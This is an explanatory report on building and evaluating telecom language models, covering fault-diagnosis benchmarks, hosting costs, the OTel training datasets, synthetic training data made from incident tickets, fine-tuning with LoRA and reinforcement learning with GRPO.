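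Their method first sorts the raw data into fixed blocks, such as signal strength, the phone's movement and the antenna's settings. The model then checks whether the test vehicle was moving faster than 40 km/h, whether the phone got fewer than 160 resource blocks (slices of radio capacity), whether it switched cells too often, and whether it was too far from the mast. A yes usually identifies the cause, and a no rules that cause out. In one example, the download speed had dropped to 421 megabits per second. The vehicle's top speed was 38 km/h, and the phone had 177 resource blocks, had switched cells once, and was never more than 86 metres from the mast. All four answers were no, so the model checked the antenna settings and correctly concluded that the antenna pointed too steeply downwards.

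Zhou and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to reproduce this reasoning. They also tested the parts of the method separately and repeated the whole comparison on TelecomTS, a dataset from a laboratory 5G network.

| Model and method | TeleLogs | TelecomTS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, prompt only | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 32B, prompt only | 12.6% | 6.1% |
| 1.5B, trained on raw data and answers | 0.7% | 5.0% |
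| 1.5B, trained on raw data with explanations | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, trained on sorted data | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| 1.5B, full method | 94.2% | 64.7% |

Sorting the data and training on the checks worked far better together than either did alone. Still, the 94.2% score is less useful for choosing between models than it appears. Random guessing among eight causes would be right 12.5% of the time, so the untrained 32-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. The smaller models did much worse than chance, presumably because they often failed to give a usable answer. GPT-5 had scored 80 on the same benchmark a year earlier with no telecom training. Zhou and colleagues did not include a frontier model or test the procedure as a prompt.

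The checks also come straight from the benchmark's definitions of the causes. If the eight causes are equally common and a yes always identifies the right one, a short script that ran the four checks and guessed among the other four causes would be right 62.5% of the time. The most useful lesson for an operator is that ordinary software should do the checks that have a clear threshold, and the model should get the results and handle the cases they don't settle. Most of the trained model's remaining errors were in those cases, where a badly tilted antenna and a stronger neighbouring cell produce similar readings.

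A procedure might help a frontier model at least as much. In a TeleLogs case shown by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrongly attributed a drop in speed to the phone switching cells at the same moment, and never checked the antenna's tilt. A prompt listing the checks would have included that one. Neither paper reports testing a frontier model with such a prompt, which would show how much of the specialised models' lead comes from having learned the rules of the test.

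Real incidents rarely come with a list of eight possible causes. Zhou and colleagues leave faults in the core and transport networks, such as the failed router card, to future work. The operator's own engineers would have to supply the procedure for diagnosing that fault, with steps such as finding the device that all the silent sites share.

Retrieval helps when the answer is in a document. For the failed card, it could find the manufacturer's explanation of an alarm code or the report on a similar failure last year. Zhou and colleagues recommend it for both purposes but give no measurements. An operator can use the search and ranking models in the *OTel* collection with any model, including a paid one, to write the answer.

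### Using more than one model

After the October 2025 results, the GSMA recommended a hybrid approach. Powell's *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* describes this as combining the broad reasoning of general models with the precision of specialised components. The idea is plausible because different models had won different tests, but the GSMA had tested the models one at a time and had no score for a combined system. Combining them would also not help much with turning an operator's request into a valid configuration, because all of them did badly at that task, with even the top scores below 30.

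AT&T has the best-known system of this kind. GSMA Intelligence describes it as software that picks a model based on the speed, cost and quality each request needs, and can switch models mid-conversation. AT&T says its costs for running AI have fallen by up to 90%. That figure may be the best case among many, and AT&T has not said how often the cheaper model gave a worse answer.

A system that picks a model for each request based on difficulty can pick the wrong one, because it has to judge the difficulty before any model has worked on the request, and a fault that looks routine may not be. The operator also has to test and update several models. A simpler system avoids the first problem by using a fixed model for each type of task. For example, questions about public standards could go to a paid model, while anything that contains customer data stays on an in-house one.

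### What 20,000 alarms a day would cost

Suppose an operator receives 20,000 alarms a day, which its existing software groups into 2,000 incidents. A model gets one request per incident and returns a suspected cause. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists the paid price used below, which is for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The other figures are round assumptions that an operator should replace with its own.

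| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Text per incident | 4,000 tokens in, 2,000 tokens out |
| Paid access | $10 per million tokens in, $50 per million out |
| Self-hosting hardware | Two rented 80 GB GPUs at $3 an hour each |
| Speed with several requests at once | 300 output tokens per second per GPU |
| Staff for self-hosting | Half an engineer's time, $75,000 a year |

With paid access, each incident costs 4 cents for input and 10 cents for output. That comes to $280 a day, or about $102,000 a year. Self-hosting costs $144 a day for the GPUs and $205 a day for the engineer, or about $128,000 a year. Paid access is therefore slightly cheaper, but self-hosting becomes cheaper above roughly 2,500 incidents a day. If the paid price halves, the break-even point doubles to 5,000.

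The hardware would be idle most of the time, since 2,000 incidents a day need an average of 46 output tokens per second. The second GPU covers breakdowns and alarm storms. The speed depends on good serving software. With the default set-up, TelecomGPT-R1's developers measured about 16 tokens per second for a single request, enough for fewer than 700 incidents a day.

Self-hosting becomes cheaper than paid access at higher volumes. If the operator sent all 20,000 alarms to the model separately, paid access would cost $2,800 a day, or just over $1 million a year, while self-hosting on four GPUs would cost about $180,000. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, nearly 4,000 times as many as in the example, so it has a clear reason to run its own models. GSMA Intelligence argues that the same reasoning applies proportionally to smaller operators. This is doubtful, because a small operator still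 needs the engineer and the spare GPU.

An agent that searches through logs step by step uses far more text than a single request does. On the Kubernetes incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47% at $5.38 per diagnosis, and Gemma 4 31B scored 37% at 14 cents. At 2,000 incidents a day, Claude would cost $10,760 a day and Gemma $280. An operator can also get the low price without the GPUs or the engineer by buying access to an open model like Gemma from a hosting company, but its data then leaves its premises.

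Mistakes could easily cost more than any of this. If one model's accuracy is five percentage points lower than another's, it gets 100 more incidents wrong each day. If one in ten of those errors leads to a wasted $300 site visit, the operator loses $3,000 a day, about ten times the cost of running either model in the basic example.

Accuracy on the operator's own faults should usually decide the choice, and leaderboard scores don't measure it. The operator can measure it with a few hundred closed incidents whose causes are confirmed. It should test a current frontier model, a general open model and a specialised open model on these incidents, giving each the engineers' procedure in the prompt. If the incidents can't leave the company, it can drop the frontier model and compare the two open ones. Building its own specialised model makes sense only if the existing models fall short and it has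 the staff to keep retraining it.

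## Assembling training data from standards, incidents and expert procedures

AT&T's OTel models were trained mainly on technical standards and other public documents, which describe how a network should work. Diagnosing a fault like the failed router card also takes practical knowledge, which operators rarely publish. Most of it is in incident tickets and engineers' heads. Developers therefore have plenty of text about standards but have to construct most of their examples of engineers at work.

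### The first OTel dataset

More than 100 specialists from companies and universities supplied the raw material for AT&T's first OTel models, about 1.1 million training examples. *OTel* lists where they came from:

| Contributor | Examples | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Yale University | About 680,000 | Telecom research papers, 3GPP standards, Wikipedia and other web pages |
| GSMA | 158,000 | Its reference documents and its Discover portal |
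| NetoAI | 100,000 | RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols |
| Khalifa University, Leeds, Texas at Dallas | Over 160,000 | White papers and specifications from O-RAN, an alliance that standardises open radio networks |

Each of Yale's examples had a question, an answer and a source document. AT&T wanted models that answer from retrieved passages, so each question also needed the passage that contained its answer. The team built a six-step process to find these passages in the source documents, some of which were hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

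A finished example appears in Hugging Face's *OTel-LLM-24B-IT*, the model card for one of the first OTel models. The question asks when a cell counts as operating in a certain 3G broadcast mode. The answer is that it does so when every timeslot has an individual scrambling code, which the network assigns through a particular field in a message. For a question like this, the steps work roughly as follows:

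1. Software groups the questions by source document and attaches each document's full text.
2. It cuts the text into candidate passages, both by sliding a fixed window along it and by splitting it where the subject changes.
3. It looks for hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the right one but don't answer the question. A paragraph about scrambling codes in ordinary cells would be a good one. A reranker, a model that scores how well a passage fits a question, then helps to pick the best negatives.
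4. It breaks the answer into single claims and checks each against the candidate passage. Here it would check that every timeslot has a code, that the codes are individual, and that the named field assigns them.
5. It trims the text to the smallest amount that still supports the whole answer.
6. It stores the question with the supporting passage and the hard negatives. The published example has one supporting passage and four negatives.

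The training is useful because of the hard negatives, which are passages on the same topic as the correct one that don't answer the question. A search on a real question about scrambling codes will return several passages on the topic, and the model has to learn which one answers it. It learns little from telling a passage about scrambling codes apart from one about billing.

The claim check catches answers that the source doesn't support, but it doesn't detect outdated sources. A single 3GPP specification can go through dozens of releases, so two examples based on different releases can both pass the check and contradict each other.

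### Why AT&T discarded 70% of the examples

The OTel team checked the quality of the raw data by splitting it into shards and training a search model on each. It then tested all the models on the same held-out questions. The best model ranked the right passage first for 71.1% of the questions, and the worst did so for 3.9%.

The team concluded that much of the data was noisy. That is probably right, but the shards may also have covered different subjects. A model trained only on internet protocols could do badly on questions about 3GPP even if all its training examples were perfect. A better test of the cleaning would compare a model trained on all the raw data with one trained on the cleaned data, but *OTel* doesn't report that comparison.

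The team then applied four filters in order:

- Simple rules removed malformed examples and those with very little information.
- A reranker removed questions whose passage did not fit them.
- An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, removed near-duplicates and incoherent examples.
- A last pass removed duplicates across the whole collection.

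Yale's 680,000 examples shrank to 220,334, and the other contributors' 420,000 shrank to 106,433. The remaining 326,767 examples were about 30% of the original number, and two-thirds of them came from Yale.

The reranker filter's weakness is that it depends on how well a model can assess telecom text. The general rerankers that AT&T started from did this poorly, scoring 0.35 to 0.42 before AT&T trained them, on a scale where 1 means the right passage always comes first. If the team used a similar reranker as a filter, it probably removed some good examples, most likely those with the most specialised vocabulary.

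AT&T released the result as four datasets under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence:

| Dataset | What one example contains |
|---|---|
| OTel-Embedding | A question, the passage that answers it, and up to five hard negatives |
| OTel-Reranker | A question, a passage, and a label for whether the passage is relevant |
| OTel-LLM | A question with retrieved passages, a reference answer, and a label for whether the passages are enough to answer it |
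| OTel-Safety | The same, with added cases in which the passages are insufficient and the model should decline to answer |

The datasets do not include the source documents, so a user who doubts an answer has to look up the original clause. They are in English only and consist mostly of text, largely leaving out the tables where standards put many of their limits and timer values. Researchers at the University of Leeds and the University of Texas at Dallas tested how well the trained models found passages in different types of document. The models did comparatively well on O-RAN specifications and worse on academic papers and the GSMA's own reference documents.

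### What is in OTel 2.0's 400 billion tokens

The training data for OTel 2.0 is several hundred times larger than the previous version's. According to Hugging Face's *OTel 2.0 LLM 31B IT*, an early copy of the model card, the raw documents grew from about 600 million tokens to 15 billion, and the training data from about 1 billion to 440 billion. The GSMA puts the training data at 400 billion tokens.

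Powell identifies the sources of only about 6% of the 400 billion tokens. About 15 billion came from documents by seven organisations: 3GPP, the GSMA, ETSI, ITU, O-RAN, TM Forum and CAMARA, a project that defines ways for software to use network functions. Another 10 billion or so are in the Telco Corpus, which the GSMA released with the French company Pleias. Powell describes the rest only as "additional data from AT&T", prepared with several technology companies.

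Microsoft, which provided the computing power for preparing the data, says AT&T processed about a trillion tokens of raw GSMA documents and synthetic data. AT&T generated the synthetic data with open models such as Phi-4, a small general model from Microsoft, and saved tens of millions of dollars compared with using frontier models. *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), AT&T's own account, names only the GSMA as a data provider.

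Red Hat software turned the standards into questions and answers. It works from complete sections of each document, extracts of the most important passages, summaries it writes by theme, and single facts it takes from the text. For example, it might take a 50-page document on how a phone sets up a radio connection, pick out the main steps, and write questions about what the procedure is and how it fits into the wider 5G network.

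Most of the undocumented 94% is therefore probably text that general models wrote from the same standards. There are about 29 training tokens for every raw token from the seven organisations. A later copy of the model card, hosted by FriendliAI, lists general-purpose examples of following instructions and calling tools, although Powell calls all 400 billion tokens telecom-specific. None of the partners has published how many tokens each type of data contributed.

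Red Hat also says the current corpus has produced "thousands of training examples", which is too few for 440 billion tokens. The model card gives a maximum of 4,096 tokens per example, so that total would require at least tens of millions of examples. Red Hat may be describing only one batch.

Rewriting the same standards many times helps a model remember the facts in them, because it sees each fact in several wordings. The model needs to remember those facts to answer without a document. The first OTel models answered from retrieved documents, whereas OTel 2.0 is a "true question and answer model", according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*.

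But rewriting adds no new facts, and it can repeat a misreading many times. The GSMA justifies telecom models by saying that general models misread standards, yet a general model, Phi-4, wrote much of this data. Phi-4 was given the text, which makes the task much easier than answering from memory. Even so, Red Hat doesn't describe a claim-by-claim check like the one used for the first dataset.

The Telco Corpus, also called the Telco Common Corpus, contains scientific papers, patents, standards and material from the open web, and its makers verified the licence and origin of every document, according to TelecomTV's *Telecom Common Corpus*. Powell and Stasenko argue in *Telco Common Corpus* that buyers, and increasingly courts, ask where training data came from, and that operators can safely add private data to a base whose origins they can prove. A document with a clean licence isn't necessarily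 useful, though, since a patent, for example, may describe equipment that nobody ever built. How much of the corpus went into OTel 2.0 is also unclear, because the model card lists only the 15 billion tokens from the seven organisations as raw material.

GSMA has put its own part of the standards collection on Hugging Face, with the original files next to the converted ones, so users can check whether the conversion preserved the tables.

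According to the later model card, the training data contains no alarm or failure records, performance counters, signalling data, trouble tickets or operators' network designs. AT&T's "additional data" was therefore not a record of how AT&T runs its network. The data also omits command references and configuration guides for equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Nokia and others. OTel 2.0 lacks a dedicated collection of RFCs, which the first dataset had. An engineer dealing with the failed router card would probably need the router's manual and the routing protocols more than anything in 3GPP.

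### Turning an incident ticket into a training example

NVIDIA and Tech Mahindra have published a method for making training data from incident tickets. NVIDIA says the sample tickets in their guide are entirely synthetic but imitate real ones. An operator can substitute its own tickets.

Take an invented incident. A router card stops responding one night, and the twelve radio sites behind it go offline. An engineer resets the card remotely, and the sites come back. She leaves this ticket:

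| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Region, domain | North, transport network |
| Priority | 1 |
| Problem type | Link down |
| Possible cause | Card not responding |
| Opened, closed | 02:14, 02:52 |
| Engineer's notes | All ports on card 3 down. Reset card. Sites back. |
| Close code | Remote reset |

The ticket first has to pass several filters, described in NVIDIA's accompanying tutorial. One script uses keywords in the resolution code to sort incidents into those solved remotely, those that needed someone on site, and unknown. "Remote reset" puts this ticket in the remote group. The next script removes incidents that cleared without any action, and a third keeps only the remote group. Two more keep the 16 most common fault types and then the 10 most common ways of resolving them. A broken link and a remote reset would probably both qualify. Finally, the tutorial caps each fault type at 1,000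 examples so that the most common faults don't dominate the training.

The surviving ticket records what the engineer did but little about how she decided. The operator's experts supply some of the missing reasoning in a written guideline for each type of problem. The guidelines cover which alarms to look up, when to restart a device, and how to recognise a power cut or a broken fibre.

A teacher model (a larger model that writes examples for a smaller one to learn from) then receives the ticket and the guideline. The guide uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In a first pass, it writes a series of actions that match the tools the trained model will have. In a second pass, it adds a reason for each action. For the invented ticket, the result might be:

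| Tool call | Result | Reason added in the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Query the alarm | Still active, 12 sites unreachable | Confirm that the fault is real and present |
| Query the router's health | Card 3 silent, power normal | All 12 sites connect through this card |
| Run a remote action: reset card 3 | Card restarts | With power normal, the card may only have hung |
| Verify recovery | 12 of 12 sites reachable | An alarm can clear before service returns |
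| Close the incident | Code: remote reset | The reset restored service |

Next, software merges repetitive steps, such as two queries in a row by the teacher for the same alarm, into one. It then converts the sequence into the format of Qwen3-32B, the model being trained, so that reasoning, tool calls and results alternate as they would in a real incident. It also sorts the examples so that training starts with short, simple incidents and moves on to longer ones.

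The last step sets some incidents aside for testing. The guide turns off an optional filter for removing training examples that overlap with test material. With real tickets, this could inflate the test scores, because the same card may fail in the same way every month and leave nearly identical tickets in both the training and test sets. An operator can avoid that by training on older incidents and testing on newer ones, or by keeping all the tickets from each site in the same set.

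### What the model learns wrongly from tickets

The filters would reject the original router card incident because a technician had to replace the card. At first, the two faults look the same on an engineer's screen, with the card silent and the sites offline. But the training data includes only the case in which the reset worked. A model trained on it is likely to predict that resets will work and may be slow to send a technician. The guide does give the model a tool for arranging site visits, but few of its examples can end with a visit. An operator could fix this by keeping some incidents that required a site visit, with the remote checks as the steps and the dispatch as the correct ending.

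Removing alarms that cleared by themselves causes a similar problem. NVIDIA says the finished model can use past patterns to filter out such alarms, but the first filters delete the incidents it would need to learn those patterns from. An operator should therefore keep a sample of self-cleared alarms for which the correct action is to wait and check again.

Rare faults also drop out of the data, because an incident is kept only if both its fault and its solution are common. A fault that happens twice a year has almost no chance of being included, and an incident like AT&T's outage of February 2024 would be lost. Concentrating on common faults is a sensible way to save engineers' time, but rare faults will still occur in service, and the model may misidentify them as familiar ones. NVIDIA suggests letting the model look up similar past incidents when a case is unusual. It would also help to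 borrow the idea behind OTel-Safety and include rare incidents in which the correct response is to hand the case to an engineer.

The teacher model introduces its own errors. In the example, it made up the "power normal" result, as the engineer's notes never mention the power supply. Its input for writing the steps also appears to include the closing note, which records that the reset worked. Its reasoning can therefore look sound but reach a conclusion more confidently than an engineer could have at 02:14. The second pass won't catch this, since the same model is explaining its own steps. The trained model then learns these mistakes, including any that the teacher makes regularly.

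Engineers can catch some of these errors by reading a sample of the finished examples for each fault type. Software can reject examples that break simple rules, such as checking a card's power before resetting it. For later versions, NVIDIA proposes using a language model to grade the reasoning and adding deliberate errors to the examples so that the model being trained learns to notice and correct them.

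Close codes are unreliable because people enter them by hand, and an engineer near the end of a shift may choose "Resolved" for everything. Since the guide sorts tickets by these codes, a careless one can put a ticket in the wrong group or remove it altogether. Even an accurate code may describe only a temporary fix. Suppose the invented card fails again two days later and a technician finds a hardware fault. The first ticket would still list a remote reset as the solution, and a model trained on it would learn the wrong fix. Operators can find many such cases by linking tickets about the same equipment within, say, 30 days, and can then use the technician's findings as the answer for every linked ticket.

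Leaving vendor manuals out of the training data does less harm in this set-up because the model doesn't have to write the commands itself. It calls a tool to reset a router card, for example, and ordinary software sends the right command for that make of router. But the model still has to interpret alarm codes and log lines that differ between manufacturers. Operators usually have the manuals for their own equipment, so the simplest solution is to let the model search them, if the vendors' terms allow it.

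### Anonymised and synthetic records

In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that 54% of operators named data problems as their biggest barrier. NVIDIA added that the most valuable network and customer data is too sensitive to use directly.

Anonymising the records is one way around this. For the invented ticket, software would delete the engineer's name and replace the names of the router and the twelve sites. It has to use the same replacement each time a name appears. Otherwise, nobody can tell that all twelve sites connect through one router, and a model can't learn diagnosis from the ticket. If the software also changes an incident's timestamps, it has to shift them all by the same amount to preserve the order of the alarms.

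The details that keep the records useful also make them easier to trace. Someone who knows that a certain town lost service for 38 minutes may recognise the incident even with the names removed, and a detailed enough map of connections can identify a network. Engineers' notes are the hardest part to clean because they may mention a customer, a street or a door code in any wording.

An operator can also generate synthetic records, which describe no real event. SoftBank uses two NVIDIA tools, NeMo Anonymizer and NeMo Safe Synthesizer, to produce datasets with the same structure and statistical patterns as its real performance and configuration data. It trains its telecom model and specialised agents on these datasets. NVIDIA doesn't report how these models compare with ones trained on the real data.

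Synthetic data probably works better for performance counters than for incidents. Traffic on a cell follows regular daily patterns that software can imitate, but a synthetic incident has to show correctly how one event caused another. A generator might produce a ticket in which a router card fails and twelve sites go silent, even though none of them connects through that router. Each field would look realistic, but the incident could not have happened. A generator might also make every broken component raise an alarm, although some fail silently.

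Rare faults also remain difficult. If the real data contains three cases of a serious configuration error, the generator may leave that error out or copy the cases so closely that the result is no longer anonymous.

Simulating faults on a map of the network, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did, avoids impossible combinations and makes the true cause certain. An operator can simulate as many rare faults as it likes, but only of types the simulator's designers thought of.

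An operator that trains an open-weight model on its own machines may not need synthetic records for privacy, since the real tickets stay on its own systems. It needs them mainly to work with an outside supplier or to publish a dataset. It should still remove customers' details before training, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to users. Whatever it trains on, it should test the model on real incidents that were not used to develop either the model or the synthetic data generator, because a model that does well on synthetic tickets may only have learned the generator's rules for writing them.

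## Training a language model for telecom operations

AT&T, AdaptKey and Khalifa University all built their telecom models from general models that could already write, follow instructions and do some mathematics. Further training changes the model's weights in up to three stages. The first stage trains the model on raw telecom text, which adds facts and vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate worked answers, and reinforcement learning trains it on questions that software can mark. Developers often skip a stage. AT&T's first OTel models and AdaptKey's model used only SFT, TelecomGPT-R1-9B used SFT and reinforcement learning, and OTel 2.0 used raw text and SFT.

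### Continued training on raw text

A model trained on raw text learns to predict each next token of a document. For example, a standard might state that a 3G cell is in a certain broadcast mode when every timeslot has its own scrambling code. After reading the first half of that sentence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that follows. This training doesn't require anyone to write questions, so a developer can use every document it has.

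OTel 2.0 is the only one of these models whose published recipe includes this stage. According to the later Hugging Face model card, AT&T mixed documents with question-and-answer examples. The model trains on every token of a document, but only on the answer in a question-and-answer example. Each example can hold at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so a long standard is split into pieces. If a clause depends on a definition fifty pages earlier, the model may learn the clause without the definition.

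Failures at this stage are easy to miss because the model still writes fluently. It may complete the sentence about scrambling codes perfectly but fail to name the mode when someone describes the timeslots. It may also start writing like a standards document, ignoring the requested format or continuing past the answer. AT&T added general instruction-following examples, presumably to prevent this. It has not published a version trained without the raw documents, so it is hard to say how much those documents helped.

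### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, the model sees a prompt and a good answer, and training makes that answer more likely. *TelecomGPT-R1* gives the standard formula for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each correct token given the tokens before it. The developer averages this over all the examples. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

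SFT is a quick way to teach a format or a sequence of checks. Its main weakness is that every token counts equally in the loss. In a 300-token diagnosis, a single token may name the cause. If the model predicts all the others well but gives the right cause a probability of 1%, the average loss rises by only about 0.015. A model can therefore have a very low loss and still get most diagnoses wrong.

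During SFT, the model also predicts each token from correct earlier tokens, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. In use, it may misread one number in the first line of a diagnosis and then reason consistently from that error to the wrong cause.

### OTel's thirty models

AT&T and its partners used SFT and related methods to train 30 models for the three steps of answering from documents. An embedding model finds passages that might help, a reranker puts the best ones first, and a language model writes the answer. All 30 had full-parameter training, which means that training could change every weight. *OTel* reports the gains over the original models:

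| Type | Models | Parameters | Measure | Gain | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 10 | 22 million to 8 billion | NDCG@10 | 9.6 to 60.2 points | 93.5% |
| Reranking | 3 | 0.6 to 8 billion | MRR@10 | 0.535 to 0.598 | 0.952 |
| Answering | 17 | 270 million to 32 billion | Share of answers judged correct | 3.7 to 10.0 points | 88.2% |

The first two measures are higher when a model puts the right passage nearer the top of its first ten results. For MRR@10, a question scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

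During training, an embedding model scores how similar a question is to the right passage and to several wrong ones. Training converts these scores into shares that add up to 100% and adjusts the model to raise the right passage's share. The hard negatives in OTel's data have large shares at first, so the model learns the most from them.

The search models improved much more than the answering models, probably because the test gave the answering models the right passage. General models are already good at finding an answer in a given text, but they are much worse at ranking passages full of unfamiliar abbreviations. An operator that already has a language model it likes could therefore get most of the benefit by adding OTel's embedding model and reranker.

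The choice of starting model also mattered a lot. OTel's 1.2-billion-parameter model answered 74.4% of questions correctly, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter model. The latter improved from 66.2% to 73.2%, according to Hugging Face's *OTel-LLM-4B-IT*. The 8.3-billion-parameter model reached 79.6% and beat several models two to four times its size. A 27-billion-parameter model scored highest.

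All these scores come from examples that the team held back from the training collection, 10% for the embedding and language models and 5% for the rerankers. The test questions therefore resemble the training questions more closely than an engineer's would. GPT-4o mini, a small general model, graded the written answers against the supplied passages and a reference answer, so an answer that repeats an outdated passage would count as correct.

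### Training a model to decline

If the search finds nothing useful, a language model tends to answer anyway, and its unsupported answer looks just like a supported one. The OTel team trained its models to decline in such cases, using the OTel-LLM labels that mark insufficient passages. It also trained its Safety models to do this with the extra examples in OTel-Safety.

Removing the supporting passage from the published scrambling-code example leaves only the four hard negatives. None of them answers the question, so the model should decline to answer. This kind of training example is useful because the remaining passages look relevant, and a model that only checks whether the topic matches will wrongly answer.

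A developer has to measure how often the model answers without the passage it needs and how often it declines when it has that passage. Measuring only the first error would give a perfect score to a useless model that declined every question. Suppose engineers ask 1,000 questions and the search finds the necessary passage for 800 of them. If the model declines 90% of the other 200, it still gives 20 unsupported answers. If it also declines 5% of the 800, engineers have to look up 40 answers themselves, even though the search had found the passages.

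The OTel team has published neither rate. Featherless AI's *OTel-LLM-12B-Safety* (2026), a hosting company's page for one of the models with the extra training, recommends it for safety-critical applications but gives no figures. For the ordinary models, Hugging Face's *OTel LLM 20B IT* says the model will decline when it lacks context, but the card for the 4-billion-parameter model tells users to add an instruction about declining or switch to a Safety version. An operator should probably follow the second card's advice and measure both rates on its own documents.

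Even perfect training of this kind would only teach the model to decline when the retrieved passage contains no answer. If the search returns the manual for an older version of the router, the passage does contain an answer, which may be outdated, and the training would not lead the model to decline.

### LoRA, and whether AdaptKey's model forgot anything

LoRA is a cheaper alternative to full-parameter training. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, A and B. The finished model uses

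W + (α/r) × BA

where r, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers for it, or 3% as many. AdaptKey trained its 30-billion-parameter model this way in 84 hours on four GPUs, whereas AT&T's large full-parameter runs used 256.

Any further training can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model might learn 3GPP well but lose the ability to write valid code or call tools in the right format. Red Hat (2026) argues that neither LoRA nor ordinary SFT accounts for which abilities the developer wants to keep. Red Hat promotes a rival method, but its argument is sound. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but the model runs on the sum of those weights and the new ones, and a large enough addition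 can change any behaviour.

AdaptKey chose several settings to limit the damage:

| Setting | Value | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005, after a gradual start | Small changes at each step |
| Passes through the data | 1.03, over 1.3 million examples | Less memorising |
| Dropout | 0.1 | Less reliance on any one part of the added matrices |
| Rank and α | 64 and 128 | Limits how complicated the change is, but doubles its size |

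The first three are sensible precautions, but the fourth is more doubtful. AdaptKey describes the 2:1 ratio of α to rank as gentler, yet a higher ratio makes the addition in the formula larger. TelecomGPT-R1-9B and a LoRA version of OTel 2.0 use the same ratio, so it is a common choice rather than a special protection.

AdaptKey concludes that its strategy worked and preserved the model's general abilities, but the published evidence does not show that those abilities were preserved. The model improved on all eight tests, raising its total from 538 to 596 out of 800. Every test was about telecom, so the results don't measure general coding, handling of unusual instructions or tool use. AdaptKey also let the models retry low-scoring answers up to five times and kept the best score, which could hide a loss of reliability. It mentions that telling the model it was a telecom expert hurt its answers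 to ethics questions, so the model was evidently tried on other subjects, but the model card has no scores for them.

Another concern is that the model may have begun to memorise its training data. Its loss on telecom examples held back from training fell to 0.108 after 3,000 steps, but was 0.150 for the version AdaptKey released, which came from the end of training at step 10,500. By the SFT formula, the typical probability of a correct token dropped from about 90% to 86%. The rise in loss may also be noise, since the loss had already varied between 0.108 and 0.145, and AdaptKey gives no figures between steps 3,000 and 10,500.

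Anyone can settle the question about forgetting by downloading the original Nemotron model and AdaptKey's version and giving both the same general tests, with one attempt per question. Repeating the training would be harder because the dataset on AdaptKey's public page has 876,000 rows, not 1.3 million.

AT&T has tried three approaches with OTel 2.0. Red Hat reports that AT&T first trained every weight. The later model card describes a version made with orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), which identifies the directions in each weight matrix that matter most to the model's existing behaviour and changes only the others. AT&T allowed about 35% of each matrix to change, a cautious setting. The third version uses LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. OSFT addresses the problem more directly than AdaptKey's settings do, but the card doesn't compare OTel 2.0 with the original Gemma on general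 tasks, so OSFT's success is also unproven.

### How TelecomGPT-R1-9B got its worked examples

TelecomGPT-R1-9B started as Qwen3.5-9B, a general open-weight model. Wang and colleagues first trained it with LoRA on 67,427 worked examples in four groups:

| Group | Share | Main sources | How software checks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 50.7% | 3GPP and O-RAN specifications | Matches the chosen option |
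| Knowledge | 21.5% | Standards, papers, operators' glossaries | Matches the chosen option |
| Modelling | 17.4% | Textbooks, mathematics papers, open-source radio software | Tests whether two formulas or numbers are equivalent, or matches the option |
| Fault | 10.4% | Synthetic 5G drive tests | Applies the diagnostic rules |

Larger models wrote the reasoning, using a different method for each kind of question. For mathematics, the reasoning included Python code, which software ran again to confirm the result. All the examples then went through another filter, in which a model received the reasoning as the start of its answer and had to finish it. An example was kept only if the model reached the correct answer. This filter can't remove mistaken reasoning that still points to the right option.

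The reasoning in the fault examples is the most reliable because it follows a fixed set of rules, a method Wang and colleagues call rule replay. For each example, the teacher model calculates the relevant quantities from the logs, records which diagnostic rules they trigger, and then names the cause. In one test case, the speed did not recover when the phone switched cells (it fell by 30.69 megabits per second), and the antenna pointed 23 degrees downwards. Together these triggered the rule for excessive tilt, so the trained model named the tilt as the cause.

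An engineer can check such an answer line by line, which is an advantage over free-form reasoning, but the rules have to exist first. To get such answers about its router cards, an operator would have to write down which readings distinguish a dead card from a hung one, and a mistake in those rules would appear in every example.

### Reinforcement learning from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) with several changes from a later version called DAPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and software gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of an attempt measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

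A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to explain a slow 5G connection, and two name the right cause. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The two large positive advantages balance the six small negative ones. The less common result in a group always gets the advantage of larger magnitude, so if seven attempts had been correct, each would have received only +0.38, and the one wrong attempt would have received −2.65.

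If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is common with easy questions. If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will be all correct, compared with fewer than 1% if it gets the question right half the time. DAPO removes these groups before each update, so the computing goes to questions that the model gets right only sometimes.

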